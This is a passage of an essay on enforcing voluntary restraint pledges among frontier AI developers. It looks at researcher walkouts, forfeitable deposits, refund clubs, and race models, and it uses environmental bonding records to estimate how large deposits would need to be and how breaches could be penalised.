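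The author admits having no risk-free way to confirm that someone controls a work email address. The site would also publish employees' names as the walkout began, ending their secrecy just when they most needed protection. They could lose their jobs, and some don't have the savings to go without pay. Researchers on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if dismissed, so they could lose the right to stay in the United States during a three-month walkout. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the country studied elsewhere, although some are now citizens or permanent residents. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny and penalties worse than losing a job.

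The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, gives some idea of how many people might sign. A copy of its signatory list from the day it came out has 1,134 entries, of which 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. That leaves 18 for all other employers, including Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. If the same people had signed the pledge, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would each have had to reach N from among those 18, so N would have had to be well below 18. But a walkout by a dozen people at each laboratory would hardly slow any of them down.

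Even these figures probably overstate support. Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously, even though the statement didn't commit anyone to stop working. The signatories also included recruiters and sales staff, whose absence wouldn't delay a training run. Requiring signatures from a share of each laboratory's research staff would be more sensible than requiring a fixed number, but someone would have to find out how many researchers each laboratory employs.

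The author thinks the pledge would be useful even if it failed. A high count would show that many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice, and a low one would show that the public can't rely on researchers to restrain the industry, which strengthens the case for government action. The second half of this argument is weak, because a low count could equally mean that few researchers think the danger is serious enough to stop work. A survey asking people why they refused could help distinguish these explanations.

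Researchers' bargaining power also depends on how much of the work still requires them. In May, when Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, a commenter on the proposal worried that progress might depend more on resources such as data and model size than on people. The author replied that most observers think the laboratories still need their researchers, but agreed that time may be running out for a walkout to have a major effect.

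Parrack expects compute to increasingly substitute for staff, since a laboratory with more chips can run more automated researchers. A company could then respond to a walkout by giving each remaining employee more AI agents to supervise. Anthropic's June essay, as Goldstein quotes it, describes a future in which the pace of progress depends entirely on available compute. In that future, a signature from whoever controls the chips would matter more than signatures from the people who used to do the research.

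## How does a forfeitable deposit keep signatories to their word?

Once an assurance contract takes effect, a signatory can still race in secret. In the four-developer game, secret racing gains it 5. Its rivals know this before they sign, so they need a reason to believe its promise. One of the oldest ways to make a promise believable is to hand over a hostage. Medieval rulers gave relatives, often children, as security for truces and treaties.

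Hostages did not always secure a promise. In 1152 John Marshal, holding Newbury castle against King Stephen of England, promised to surrender it and gave Stephen his young son William as security. John then used the truce to bring in more men and supplies. According to a biography of William from the 1220s, when Stephen threatened to hang the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvils to make better sons. Stephen spared William. The security failed because John valued his son less than the castle and Stephen would not carry out his threat.

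### Why the holder must be hard to persuade

Schelling (1980; first published 1960) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* why even a sincere promise may need collateral. A kidnapper may want to free a prisoner who honestly intends to stay silent, but the prisoner cannot make that promise binding. One solution is for the prisoner to confess to something that the kidnapper could reveal if the prisoner talks.

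Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea of hostages to business relationships. He distinguished commitments, which partners make to each other to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side uses to gain an advantage over a rival. Deposits from all the developers would be commitments in this sense, even though the developers compete. One reader objects, in notes on the article, that a hostage's effect depends on whether the holder, when the time comes, would do better to execute the hostage or to return it.

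Keeping a forfeited deposit is easier than killing a child held hostage, but the holder may still have reasons to give the money back. Schelling describes a buyer who bets a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house. The bet makes it expensive for him to offer more, so the seller may have to accept his price. But the seller can also offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and the third party might accept because he wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

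Like a bet, a deposit can be renegotiated. Suppose a developer breaks its pledge and then offers to start holding back again if it gets its money back. The other signatories gain more from its restraint than from punishing it, so they may well agree. A developer that expects this has much less to fear from breaking its word. Schelling suggests that a bettor either bet with so many people that nobody could negotiate with all of them, or bet with an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. For a restraint pledge, the escrow agreement should give the signatories no power to forgive a breach, even if they all want to.

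Developers that make public promises already stake their reputations on keeping them. Schelling calls this a potent means of commitment, but it works only if outsiders can see both the promise and whether the company kept it, and it fails if the company can dispute what the promise meant. Anthropic evidently thought it could bear the reputational damage when it dropped its 2023 promise to pause training.

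### Deposits, bonds and fines

A deposit, a performance bond and a fine can cost a company the same amount, but they differ in who has the money when a dispute begins. With a deposit, the escrow agent already has it. With a performance bond, a third party called the surety has promised to pay if the company does not perform, and will normally try to recover the money from the company afterward. With a fine, the company still has the money, and somebody has to make it pay.

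In *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, McEvoy (2013) sets two tests for a penalty in an agreement between sovereign states. It must be large enough to deter cheating, and somebody must be willing and able to impose it. Fines often fail the second test. A company can appeal, delay or move its assets, and a Chinese developer could ignore a fine from an American body. If the same developer had already paid a deposit, it would have to sue to get the money back.

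*Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) makes the same point about climate treaties. An institution that holds deposits only has to refuse to return them, which is much easier than collecting fines. It can also require each depositor to prove compliance, whereas a body that imposes fines usually has to prove a violation. This second advantage is smaller for AI because a developer can't easily prove that it hasn't trained a model in secret.

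A bond ties up less of the developer's money than a deposit does, and it gives the surety a reason to examine the developer before guaranteeing its promise. But the surety may dispute a claim, because it would lose money by paying too readily. If it does pay, it should be good at recovering the money from the developer. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

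### How much must a signatory stand to lose?

Let G be what a signatory gains by breaking its pledge, D its deposit, and q the probability that somebody discovers the breach and the escrow agent keeps the deposit. A signatory that complies gets its deposit back. One that cheats gains G but can expect to lose qD, so cheating does not pay if

qD ≥ G.

In the four-developer game, G is 5. If q is one half, the deposit must be at least 10, and slightly more to make complying strictly better.

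The same deposit works in the stag hunt and in chicken. The gain from racing never exceeds 5 in either game. It reaches 5 in the stag hunt if at least one rival races, and in chicken if at least one rival holds back. An expected loss of just over 5 therefore makes holding back the best choice in all three games, whatever the others do. Negotiators would not have to agree on which game they were playing, which they probably couldn't do. In a stag hunt, the deposit also provides the missing assurance, since every developer can see that its rivals would lose by racing.

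The required deposit is larger if the adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether a signatory has broken its pledge, makes mistakes. If an honest signatory has a probability w of losing its deposit by mistake, the condition becomes (q − w)D ≥ G. With q at one half and w at one tenth, the deposit must be 12.5 instead of 10, and an honest signatory loses 1.25 on average. If the adjudicator were as likely to punish honest signatories as guilty ones, no deposit of any size would deter violations.

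A very large deposit can in principle make up for a small chance of discovery, but developers can't use the money for anything else while it is tied up. The figures in the table are calculated assuming that this costs a developer 5 percent of the deposit over the life of the contract, that full restraint is worth 10 to each developer before that cost, and that the adjudicator makes no mistakes.

| Chance of losing the deposit after a breach | Smallest deposit | Cost of tying it up | What the agreement is then worth |
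|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 0.25 | 9.75 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 50 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 20 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 in 40 | 200 | 10 | 0 |

When the chance falls to 1 in 40, the deposit costs as much as the agreement is worth, and nobody has a reason to sign. The gain from cheating may also grow after the developers have paid their deposits. If a breakthrough raised it from 5 to 20, a developer would gain more by leaving the contract than it would lose by forfeiting a deposit of 10.

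### Everyone pays in, or nobody does

A deposit gives a developer a reason to keep its word but no reason to pay the deposit. Gerber and Wichardt solve this by combining the deposit with a threshold. In the first stage of their scheme, each party decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If even one declines, the institution returns all the deposits and nobody has any new duty. If everyone pays, a second stage begins, in which a party gets its deposit back only if it contributes its full share. In the journal version, *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (2009), the institution refunds each party as soon as that party has contributed.

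Let a be the cost to a party of each unit it contributes, b the benefit it gets from that unit, and c the number of units it has promised. A party that contributes nothing saves ac and gives up bc, so the deposit must exceed (a − b)c. In the developer game, a is 10, b is 5 and c is 1, so the deposit must exceed 5. This is the earlier condition with q = 1, because Gerber and Wichardt assume the institution can see what everyone contributes.

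With deposits of that size, every developer that reaches the second stage will hold back. Paying the deposit then works like signing at a threshold of four, because a developer that pays loses nothing if a rival declines and gains 10 if all the others pay.

The same bad equilibrium, in which nobody pays a deposit, is still possible, and fees make it more likely. If the institution keeps a small part of every deposit to cover its costs, a developer that expects a rival to decline does better to decline too, because it would otherwise lose the fee and gain nothing. A refund bonus larger than the fee would solve the problem.

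Each party also needs enough money for its deposit and its contribution, which together come to a little over 15 in the developer game. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing an ambitious goal into steps and returning the deposits after each one, so that the parties can use the same money again. If the developers split a year's restraint into four equal steps, each would gain only 1.25 by cheating in any one step, so a deposit slightly above that would be enough. However, any developer could then end the agreement each quarter by declining to pay the deposit again.

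Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, reject the rule that everyone must join. They argue that the threat to abandon the scheme if one country refuses is not credible, because the others would do better to make an agreement without it than to give up. They point out that almost all other countries said they would stick to the Paris climate agreement after the United States announced its withdrawal.

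The objection applies to the developer game too. If the fourth developer refuses to pay, the other three are supposed to take back their money and get 0. But they could get 5 each by paying new deposits under a contract for three. The fourth developer can foresee this, so it refuses and gets 15. The threat to walk away may be more credible in AI than in climate policy, because three developers that held back would let the fourth take the lead, while a country that cuts its emissions alone doesn't usually fall behind its neighbors in a race.

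### Deposits in the laboratory

Experiments support combining deposits with a threshold that requires everyone to join. In Cherry and McEvoy's *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2013), subjects first decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who kept their commitments got their deposits back. If too few joined, those who had paid got their deposits back immediately, and everyone played an ordinary voluntary contribution game.

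When the agreement required every player to join, the groups achieved nearly all the available gains. When it required only some of them, deposits were far less effective and in some cases disruptive. This fits the earlier experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, in which groups often failed to fill a three-person agreement because members resented those who stayed out. A deposit penalizes only people who join and then cheat, not those who refuse to join.

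*When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, an experiment on environmental agreements, distinguishes two kinds of free-riding, staying out of an agreement and joining it but not complying. Penalties for breaking the agreement did not improve compliance when nothing discouraged subjects from staying out, but the same kind of penalty improved compliance significantly when something did.

Deposits can help even when they are too small to make cheating unprofitable. In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) tested such deposits and found that they helped groups cooperate, including when subjects were unsure how much the public good would benefit them. Cherry and McEvoy conclude that paying in advance helps people coordinate. A likely reason is that people who see others pay become more confident that those others mean to cooperate.

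In a stag hunt, confidence that the others will keep their word might be all that developers need. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that forfeits a deposit of 3 to gain 5 by breaking its pledge still comes out ahead by 2, and a company deciding whether to give up billions of dollars is more likely to do that calculation than a participant in a laboratory experiment. Small deposits are therefore a poor substitute for large ones, but they are worth having if large ones prove impossible.

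### Paying the money back bit by bit

Under Gerber and Wichardt's scheme, a party that contributes 95 percent of its share forfeits as much as one that contributes nothing. Gersbach and colleagues propose a "Refunding Club" that avoids this. Each country pays an initial fee into a fund, which invests the money. Every year the fund pays part of it back to the members according to how much each has cut its emissions, with adjustments for differences between countries. A country that cuts a little less gets a little less back, and one that leaves the club loses all future refunds.

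Gersbach and colleagues prove that a large enough fund with the right refund formula can get members to follow any feasible path of emission cuts. The initial fees can be set separately from the refunds, so a club can charge poorer or more reluctant countries less without weakening anyone's reason to comply. But countries still have to want to join, and the club may have to settle for smaller cuts to make an agreement among all countries stable.

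In a numerical example with 12 world regions, the most ambitious stable agreement has each region take into account only about 27 percent of the harm its emissions do to the others. Global warming then reaches about 2.4°C, compared with 3.1°C without cooperation and 1.7 to 1.8°C under the best possible policy. The agreement closes about half the gap in total emissions between no cooperation and the best possible policy.

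The agreement needs a fund of $2.64 trillion. Gersbach and colleagues describe this as 0.326 percent of world GDP in 2015, but that percentage matches ten years of output, the length of one period in their model. The fund would be about 3.3 percent of a single year's output, which is about $81 trillion. China would be willing to pay in at most $576 billion and would receive refunds worth $756 billion in present value. Japan would pay up to $88 billion for refunds worth $40 billion, because it would also benefit from reduced climate damage.

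Gradual refunds would suit a restraint pledge in some ways. A developer that promised a six-week delay and managed five could lose a sixth of its deposit instead of all of it, so an adjudicator might be more willing to find a breach. But restraint in AI development is harder to measure than emissions, because nobody has agreed on a unit for it equivalent to tons. Weeks of delay are easy to count, but a developer could use them to prepare a larger training run.

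The result on ambition probably also carries over. A fund can make members keep a demanding promise, but it can't by itself make everyone want to join. All the leading developers might agree to a delay of a few weeks, even if some would refuse a two-year delay.

### Sanctions in models of an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) also studies voluntary pledges with penalties, in this case among AI developers. It models a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies have done well. Each pair races through an average of 100 steps toward a large prize. At every step, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and go 1.5 times as fast. But a winner that has skipped precautions loses everything with a certain probability.

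When that probability is below one third, the developers as a group do better by skipping precautions. Above about 78 percent, they take precautions without outside pressure. In between, they would do better as a group if they all took precautions, but most don't.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers commit to safety before the race, if both agree. If a developer commits and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. In the main version, the cheater's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful developer. A developer that openly refuses to commit faces no penalty.

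Voluntary commitments led to more safety in the middle range than punishment alone did. They also left developers free to take risks when the danger was low, whereas punishing every risk-taker suppressed risks worth taking. But the penalty had to be effective. When punishing a cheat slowed the partner as much as it slowed the cheat, some developers survived by making commitments and breaking them. This is a reason to have an escrow agent impose the penalty rather than rivals, who would have to spend their own time and money to do it.

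The model is less reassuring about developers that refuse to sign, because a disaster in it destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also harmed the careful developer, as the catastrophes that Amodei and others fear would, freedom to refuse would be much more dangerous. Han and colleagues use lost speed as the penalty, not money that developers pay in advance. They believe that legal contracts could enforce such commitments, but that the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to promise society a large part of any enormous profits from AI, would need significant new legal arrangements.

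Patell and Guest's recoverable cost is closer to a deposit, but it is meant for states. The main promises that AI companies made in 2026 involve no deposit.

### Could the threat of renewed racing be enough?

Developers might not need deposits if they would all start racing again as soon as one of them cheated. Fudenberg and Koh work out when this threat is enough to keep two firms from racing. Both firms keep pace with safety research as long as neither has gone faster, and both race forever if either does. They can sustain this arrangement only if each expects at least as much profit from pacing as from racing.

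How a deposit keeps signatories to their word depends on the risk of disaster from racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which that profit shrinks as its rival improves. Let v be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. Pacing can be an equilibrium if the effective risk is at least (1 − v)(α − β). Racing can be an equilibrium if that risk is at most (1 − v)α.

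In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and v is one half, so these limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective risk is 0.9, which falls between them, so both outcomes are possible. For each unit of current profit, a firm can expect 0.40 if both pace from the start and 0.345 if both race. But a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing can expect only 0.340, so it won't slow down first. The threat can keep firms in a pacing agreement, but they would still need something like an assurance contract to enter one.

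Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient, and harder when firms can act in secret. If the risk in the example is a constant 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety research, pacing breaks down once a firm can secretly build a lead big enough to cut its rival's profits by about a quarter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could let rivals learn of such a lead sooner. If the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to pace without any threat, even if its rival can hide what it is doing.

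If the developers rely on this threat, nobody has to choose the size of a deposit, find someone to hold it or ask a court to enforce it. But carrying out the threat punishes everyone. In the four-developer game, the three that kept their word would fall from 10 to 0, and the danger to the public would return. A false accusation would do the same damage as a real breach, whereas with a deposit, only the developer that the adjudicator finds at fault loses money.

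The threat to resume racing may also be less credible with four developers than with two. If one of four cheats, the other three would get 5 each by continuing to hold back and 0 by racing again, so the cheat might reasonably expect them to keep holding back. Gersbach and colleagues see the same problem in a treaty that collapses when one country refuses to join.

If the threat is credible, a much smaller deposit is enough. In the 12-month contract, if cheating always comes to light after three months and everyone then races, a developer that cheats early loses far more than it gains. The most a developer can gain is 1.25, by cheating only in the last three months, when its rivals will have no restraint left to withdraw by the time they find out. A deposit just above 1.25 would therefore be enough, compared with just over 5 if the others kept holding back after discovering the breach. But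 the escrow agent would have to keep the money for at least three months after the contract ended.

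## How large would the deposit have to be, and could a developer post it?

The four-developer game assumed a gain of 5 from cheating, so a deposit of 5 divided by the chance of losing it was enough to cancel the gain. To put the gain in dollars, negotiators would need to know how much a developer's prospects improve with each month it gets ahead. They could estimate this roughly using Gan's model of the AI race.

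### What a month's lead is worth

The model has three developers and covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each ends up with a valuable business, and one also wins a commercial prize. The earlier a developer finishes, the more likely it is to win the prize.

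Gan defines a developer's hurdle as the amount by which a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's risk, before the developer will accept the delay. A reduction of 1 percent means subtracting 0.01 from that sum.

Finishing a month sooner is worth 0.25 percent of a developer's stake because its profits arrive sooner, and another 2.5 percent because it is more likely to win the prize. But a developer that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own work, which is a third of the total. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the same delay by all three developers would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If a rule slows all three equally, each developer's chance of winning stays the same and the delay reduces the danger from everyone's work, so a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough.

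When the developers race, each spends half of its computing power on capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. Under the common rule that is best for the three of them together, only 0.06 percent of computing power goes to capability research, which is close to a complete stop. They then take 69 months to finish, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

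Developers would break a voluntary pledge to develop at that pace. At that point, another month of delay would reduce the danger by only 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent hurdle, so each developer would do better to speed up again. If only one developer kept the pledge, its rivals would cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 percent.

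Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that the prize is half of the industry's final value, that developers discount future profits by 0.25 percent a month, and that racing developers spend half of their computing power on research. The model also uses a figure for how strongly the prize favors whoever finishes first. Nobody has measured this "contest sensitivity." Gan sets it at 0.075 a month because that value makes the assumed amount of racing profitable.

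### The gain in dollars

If a developer is h months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, its chance of winning the prize is

e^(0.075h) / (e^(0.075h) + 2).

This is 33 percent with no lead and 55 percent with a lead of 12 months.

The dollar figures below are illustrative and do not come from Gan. Suppose the whole industry's stake is $3 trillion. Half of it is the prize, and the three developers share the other half equally. When they are level, each developer's stake is worth $1 trillion, because it keeps $500 billion in any case and has a one-in-three chance of winning the $1.5 trillion prize. The table shows how much a secret lead would add to that stake and how large a deposit would cancel the gain.

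| Lead from cheating | Chance of winning | Gain | Deposit, if the chance of losing it is 1 in 2 | Deposit, if the chance is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 35% | $25 billion | $51 billion | $253 billion |
| 3 months | 39% | $78 billion | $155 billion | $776 billion |
| 6 months | 44% | $159 billion | $319 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 12 months | 55% | $327 billion | $655 billion | $3.3 trillion |

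The last figure is more than the whole industry's stake. But $51 billion is enough if somebody discovers the breach before the cheat has gained more than a month, and there is a 50% chance that the adjudicator will take the deposit. Quick detection therefore greatly reduces the deposit needed. With four developers competing for the same prize, a month's lead is worth about $21 billion.

The table leaves out some gains and losses. In the model, earlier profits add $2.5 billion to the value of each month saved, but cheating also endangers the cheat's own stake. At the very slow pace of the common rule, this risk costs the cheat only about $0.8 billion per month saved. Under a milder pledge that stretched the 18 months to about 29, it would cost about $15 billion per month saved, and the net gain from a month's lead would fall to $12.5 billion. A modest pledge may therefore need a smaller deposit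 than a drastic one, but only for developers that take the danger seriously. Rivals that discovered the breach would probably speed up too, reducing the value of the lead.

The contest sensitivity is a larger source of uncertainty. Gan also considers a case in which racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. The hurdle then falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, and the value of a month's lead that comes from the prize falls from 2.5 to about 0.3 percent of a developer's stake. In the illustration, a one-month lead would be worth about $3 billion instead of $25 billion. These figures fall because Gan infers how attractive the prize is from how much danger developers accept to win it, and a less attractive prize is enough to explain why they would accept a smaller danger.

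These estimates could also be too low. In a pure winner-takes-all race, any lead would secure the prize, so even a single day's lead would be worth $1 trillion in the illustration, and quick detection would hardly shrink the deposit. The smaller figures in the table apply only if customers can still switch to a rival that finishes a little later. Late in a long pause, a month of secret work could also produce more than a month's lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that a secret project reaches the paused frontier sooner as computing power grows.

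### Could a developer raise that much?

In November 2026 Anthropic offered about $81 billion of shares to the public, which the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. That would have covered the $51 billion deposit. It would also have covered the deposit for a three-month lead if a developer that cheated were certain to lose it, but not if the chance of losing it were 1 in 2. It would not have covered the deposit for a 12-month lead.

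A company could therefore post a deposit of this size when investors are most enthusiastic, but doing so would be painful. Anthropic presumably sold the shares because it had other uses for the money, and every signatory would have to find a similar sum at about the same time. It would help to split the pledge into short steps, as Gerber and Wichardt suggest, and to hold the deposit in government bonds and pay the interest to the developer.

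### What happened to clean-up bonds

Companies in other industries already post money against their future conduct. In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), Costanza and Perrings argued that ordinary environmental regulation was producing legal battles and evasion. They proposed that a company post a bond before starting an activity whose effects nobody could yet predict, and lose it if the activity did harm. AI development is such an activity, but a bond forfeited only after a catastrophe would be of little use, since there might be nobody left to claim it. A developer would forfeit a restraint deposit for racing, before any harm occurred. The deposit also only has to match the gain from cheating, which is much smaller than the damage a catastrophe would do.

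The United States requires companies that drill for oil and gas on public land to post bonds to cover the cleanup. The amounts have usually been far too small. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Bureau of Land Management held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well in 2018, slightly less than it had held ten years earlier. Of the bonds the auditors could link to wells, 84 percent were probably too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered. Most bonds were set at the legal minimum, which had not changed since the 1950s and 1960s. Between July 2017 and April 2019, the bureau identified 89 new wells that it would have to clean up itself.

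The gap was much larger offshore. According to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, the Department of the Interior held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds in June 2023, against clean-up costs of $40 billion to $70 billion. Enforcement was weak too. More than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico were overdue for removal, and the department rarely imposed fines, a process that could take years.

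Much of the shortfall was deliberate, because the department excused companies that passed a test of financial strength. GAO found that by October 2015 the department had chosen not to require about $33 billion in bonds, out of total liabilities of $38.2 billion. A rich company may not need a clean-up bond, because the bond's purpose is to make sure that somebody can pay. A similar exemption would be a serious mistake in an AI agreement, because the deposit there is meant to deter cheating, and even a rich developer needs a reason not to cheat.

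Federal law lets some coal companies offer even less. They can "self-bond", or guarantee the clean-up with their own finances and no collateral. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) reports that some people in the field considered self-bonds riskier than before, because of bankruptcies and falling demand for coal. Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'* reports that states told the auditors that nearly a quarter of forfeited coal bonds did not cover the clean-up, partly because companies had used mining methods that their permits did not allow. A deposit based on an AI developer's stated plans could also fall short if the developer departed from them.

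Bonds for hardrock mines, which produce metals such as gold and copper, came much closer to covering the cost of cleanup. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* found that operators on public land had posted about $982 million by November 2007, and that 52 of 1,463 operations were short by a total of $61 million. The Bureau of Land Management had put the shortfall at $28 million because it compared total bonds with total costs, so a surplus at one mine offset a shortfall at another. AI deposits would likewise need to be assessed separately for each developer, since a large deposit from one does not deter another.

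In 2024 the federal government raised the minimum bonds for onshore oil and gas to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for all of a company's leases in a state, but it is now moving to reverse the increase. The Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gives companies until June 2027, a year longer than planned, to meet the statewide minimum. In June 2026 the bureau proposed returning to the old minimums of $10,000 and $25,000, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government. The bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) argues that high bonds tie up capital and discourage production, and that the bureau can still raise the bonds of risky companies individually.

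The offshore rule of 2024 would have required $6.9 billion in new guarantees. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) proposes to cut that requirement by about $6.2 billion. It would exempt companies with credit ratings as low as BB−, which is below investment grade, and would base the remaining guarantees on a sum with a 50 percent chance of covering the clean-up, instead of 70 percent.

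Offshore's *US Interior Department announces 'rollback' of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026) reports that the rollback should save the industry about $484 million a year. That is nearly 8 percent of the $6.2 billion. At the same rate, a $51 billion deposit would cost a developer about $4 billion a year, although a leading AI company might pay less than a small oil company.

Despite these failures, companies probably behave better with bonds than without them. Boyd reviewed American rules of this kind and found flaws, but concluded that they significantly improve deterrence, enforcement and the recovery of costs. For AI, the main lesson is to limit who can change the amount, because companies pay for a bond every year and so always have a reason to lobby for a smaller one. A restraint contract should therefore require every signatory to agree before anyone can lower the deposit.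 It should also set the deposit by a formula, such as a percentage of each developer's market value, because a fixed sum would soon be too small in an industry whose leading companies can double in value within a year.

### Would the money matter to a developer?

Limited liability means that a company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A court could order a developer with $50 billion in assets to pay $300 billion, but the $250 billion it couldn't pay would add no deterrence. A developer close to bankruptcy might have more reason to cheat, because its creditors would bear much of the loss if the gamble failed. A deposit solves part of this problem, since the company hands over the money before it can spend or lose it. But no company can post more than it can raise, so limited liability still caps the penalty.

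*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) compares environmental bonds with bonds that employers might demand from workers to stop them from shirking. It identifies three limits: moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions. Moral hazard can affect the holder of a bond as well as the person who posts it. For example, an employer that keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to accuse honest workers.

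Shogren and colleagues also describe how some employers instead pay more than the going rate, so that workers have something to lose if they are dismissed, while others start people on low wages that rise over the years. AI developers could similarly receive benefits that they would lose by cheating, or build up a deposit from part of each quarter's revenue. A deposit that grows slowly offers little protection at first, so it would suit a contract whose demands also start small.

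A developer has to decide whether to cheat before it knows whether it will win the race. Winning might make it so rich that the deposit seems trivial, but a month's lead raises its chance of winning only from 33 to 35 percent in the illustration. If it cheated, it would probably still lose the race, and it might also lose $51 billion.

That reply is weaker if the people in charge want something that can't be measured in money, such as power, or the assurance that a rival they distrust won't build superintelligence first. If they valued winning at ten times the $1.5 trillion in the illustration, a one-month lead would require a deposit of about $506 billion with a 50% chance of forfeiture, which no developer could post. Cash deposits are therefore more likely to work for short slowdowns agreed to while a small lead is still unlikely to decide the race. They are much less likely to stop a developer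 that believes it is a few weeks from superintelligence.

Large deposits could also favor rich companies. Google and Meta have other businesses that could help pay for one, while a younger developer would have to sell shares or borrow. The offshore bonds raised the same concern, since small businesses would have borne roughly $6 billion of the $6.9 billion burden, according to *Offshore*.

One option is to require smaller deposits from developers that have less to gain. In the illustration, a developer 12 months behind two level rivals gains about $16 billion by catching up by a month, while one 12 months ahead gains $28 billion by extending its lead by a month. The laggard's deposit could therefore be about 40 percent smaller than the leader's. The laggard might still find it harder to raise the money, so the other signatories might have to lend it part of the deposit. A small company far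 from the frontier would not need to sign unless a government made the deposit a condition of developing AI.

### Shares, chips and research findings

A developer that is short of cash could put newly issued shares in escrow. If it broke its pledge and forfeited the shares, its existing shareholders would lose that part of the company. In the illustration, a one-month lead raises a developer's expected value from $1 trillion to about $1.025 trillion, so losing 2.5 percent of the company would cancel the gain. If breaking the pledge had only a 50 percent chance of leading to forfeiture, the developer would have to post about 5 percent, or 49 percent for a 12-month lead.

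Shares have an advantage over cash because they become more valuable if the cheat wins, so a penalty of 5 percent of the company grows with the prize. But much like coal self-bonds, they lose their value if the company fails, so a developer on the verge of collapse would lose little by giving up 5 percent of itself. Shares are also awkward collateral for a developer inside a larger company. Most of the value of Google's shares, for instance, doesn't depend on winning this race.

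Forfeiting computing capacity would affect the race more directly. The penalty would be similar to the loss of speed that Han and colleagues impose on cheats in their model. In Gan's model, research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, so taking away a quarter of that power would slow research by only about 13 percent, and the cheat would take seven or eight months to lose a one-month lead. The developer might not slow down at all, because it could take the missing chips from its customers and lose revenue instead, as it would with a cash deposit. To guarantee a slowdown, the agreement would have to limit the computing power the developer used for research, and somebody would have to check compliance.

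A government could also require developers to hold a license to train frontier models and suspend it after a breach. Losing the right to train could cost a developer far more than any deposit, and the license wouldn't tie up capital. But developers can't create such a license by contract, and a government might hesitate to suspend its country's leading AI company, particularly if foreign rivals were close behind.

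The most unusual penalty, and potentially a powerful one, would be to make a developer that cheated publish what it had learned. In Gan's model of three developers, if all of them published their capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's AI, and each would have to consider all the danger its research added. The three would then slow to the pace of the common rule without any penalty.

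Publication after a breach is a weaker measure than publication by everyone all the time. It removes the lead of a cheat that gets caught, but leaves it no worse off than if it had complied. Since it might not get caught, cheating would still pay on average. If q is the chance that the adjudicator discovers the breach and imposes both penalties, the gain G and the deposit D must satisfy

qD ≥ (1 − q)G.

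With a gain of $25 billion, the deposit falls from $51 billion to $25 billion if q is one half, but only from $253 billion to $228 billion if q is one tenth.

In the model, developers publish everything at once. Gan notes that a delay would restore part of the lead, that developers could keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever the others published. If the cheat were ahead of everyone else, publishing its methods would help outsiders catch up with the frontier that the signatories had agreed to slow. Sharing the findings only with the other signatories would reduce that risk, but it would require trusting them to keep the findings secret and not use them to speed up. A mistaken verdict would also be harder to correct, because nobody can take back a published discovery the way an escrow agent can return money.

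## How would anyone know that a pledge had been broken?

Every penalty discussed so far, from a lost deposit to forced publication, works only if somebody can show that a developer broke its pledge. An escrow agent cannot act on a promise to "develop more slowly". The contract has to define a breach precisely enough that two examiners with the same records would agree on whether one had occurred.

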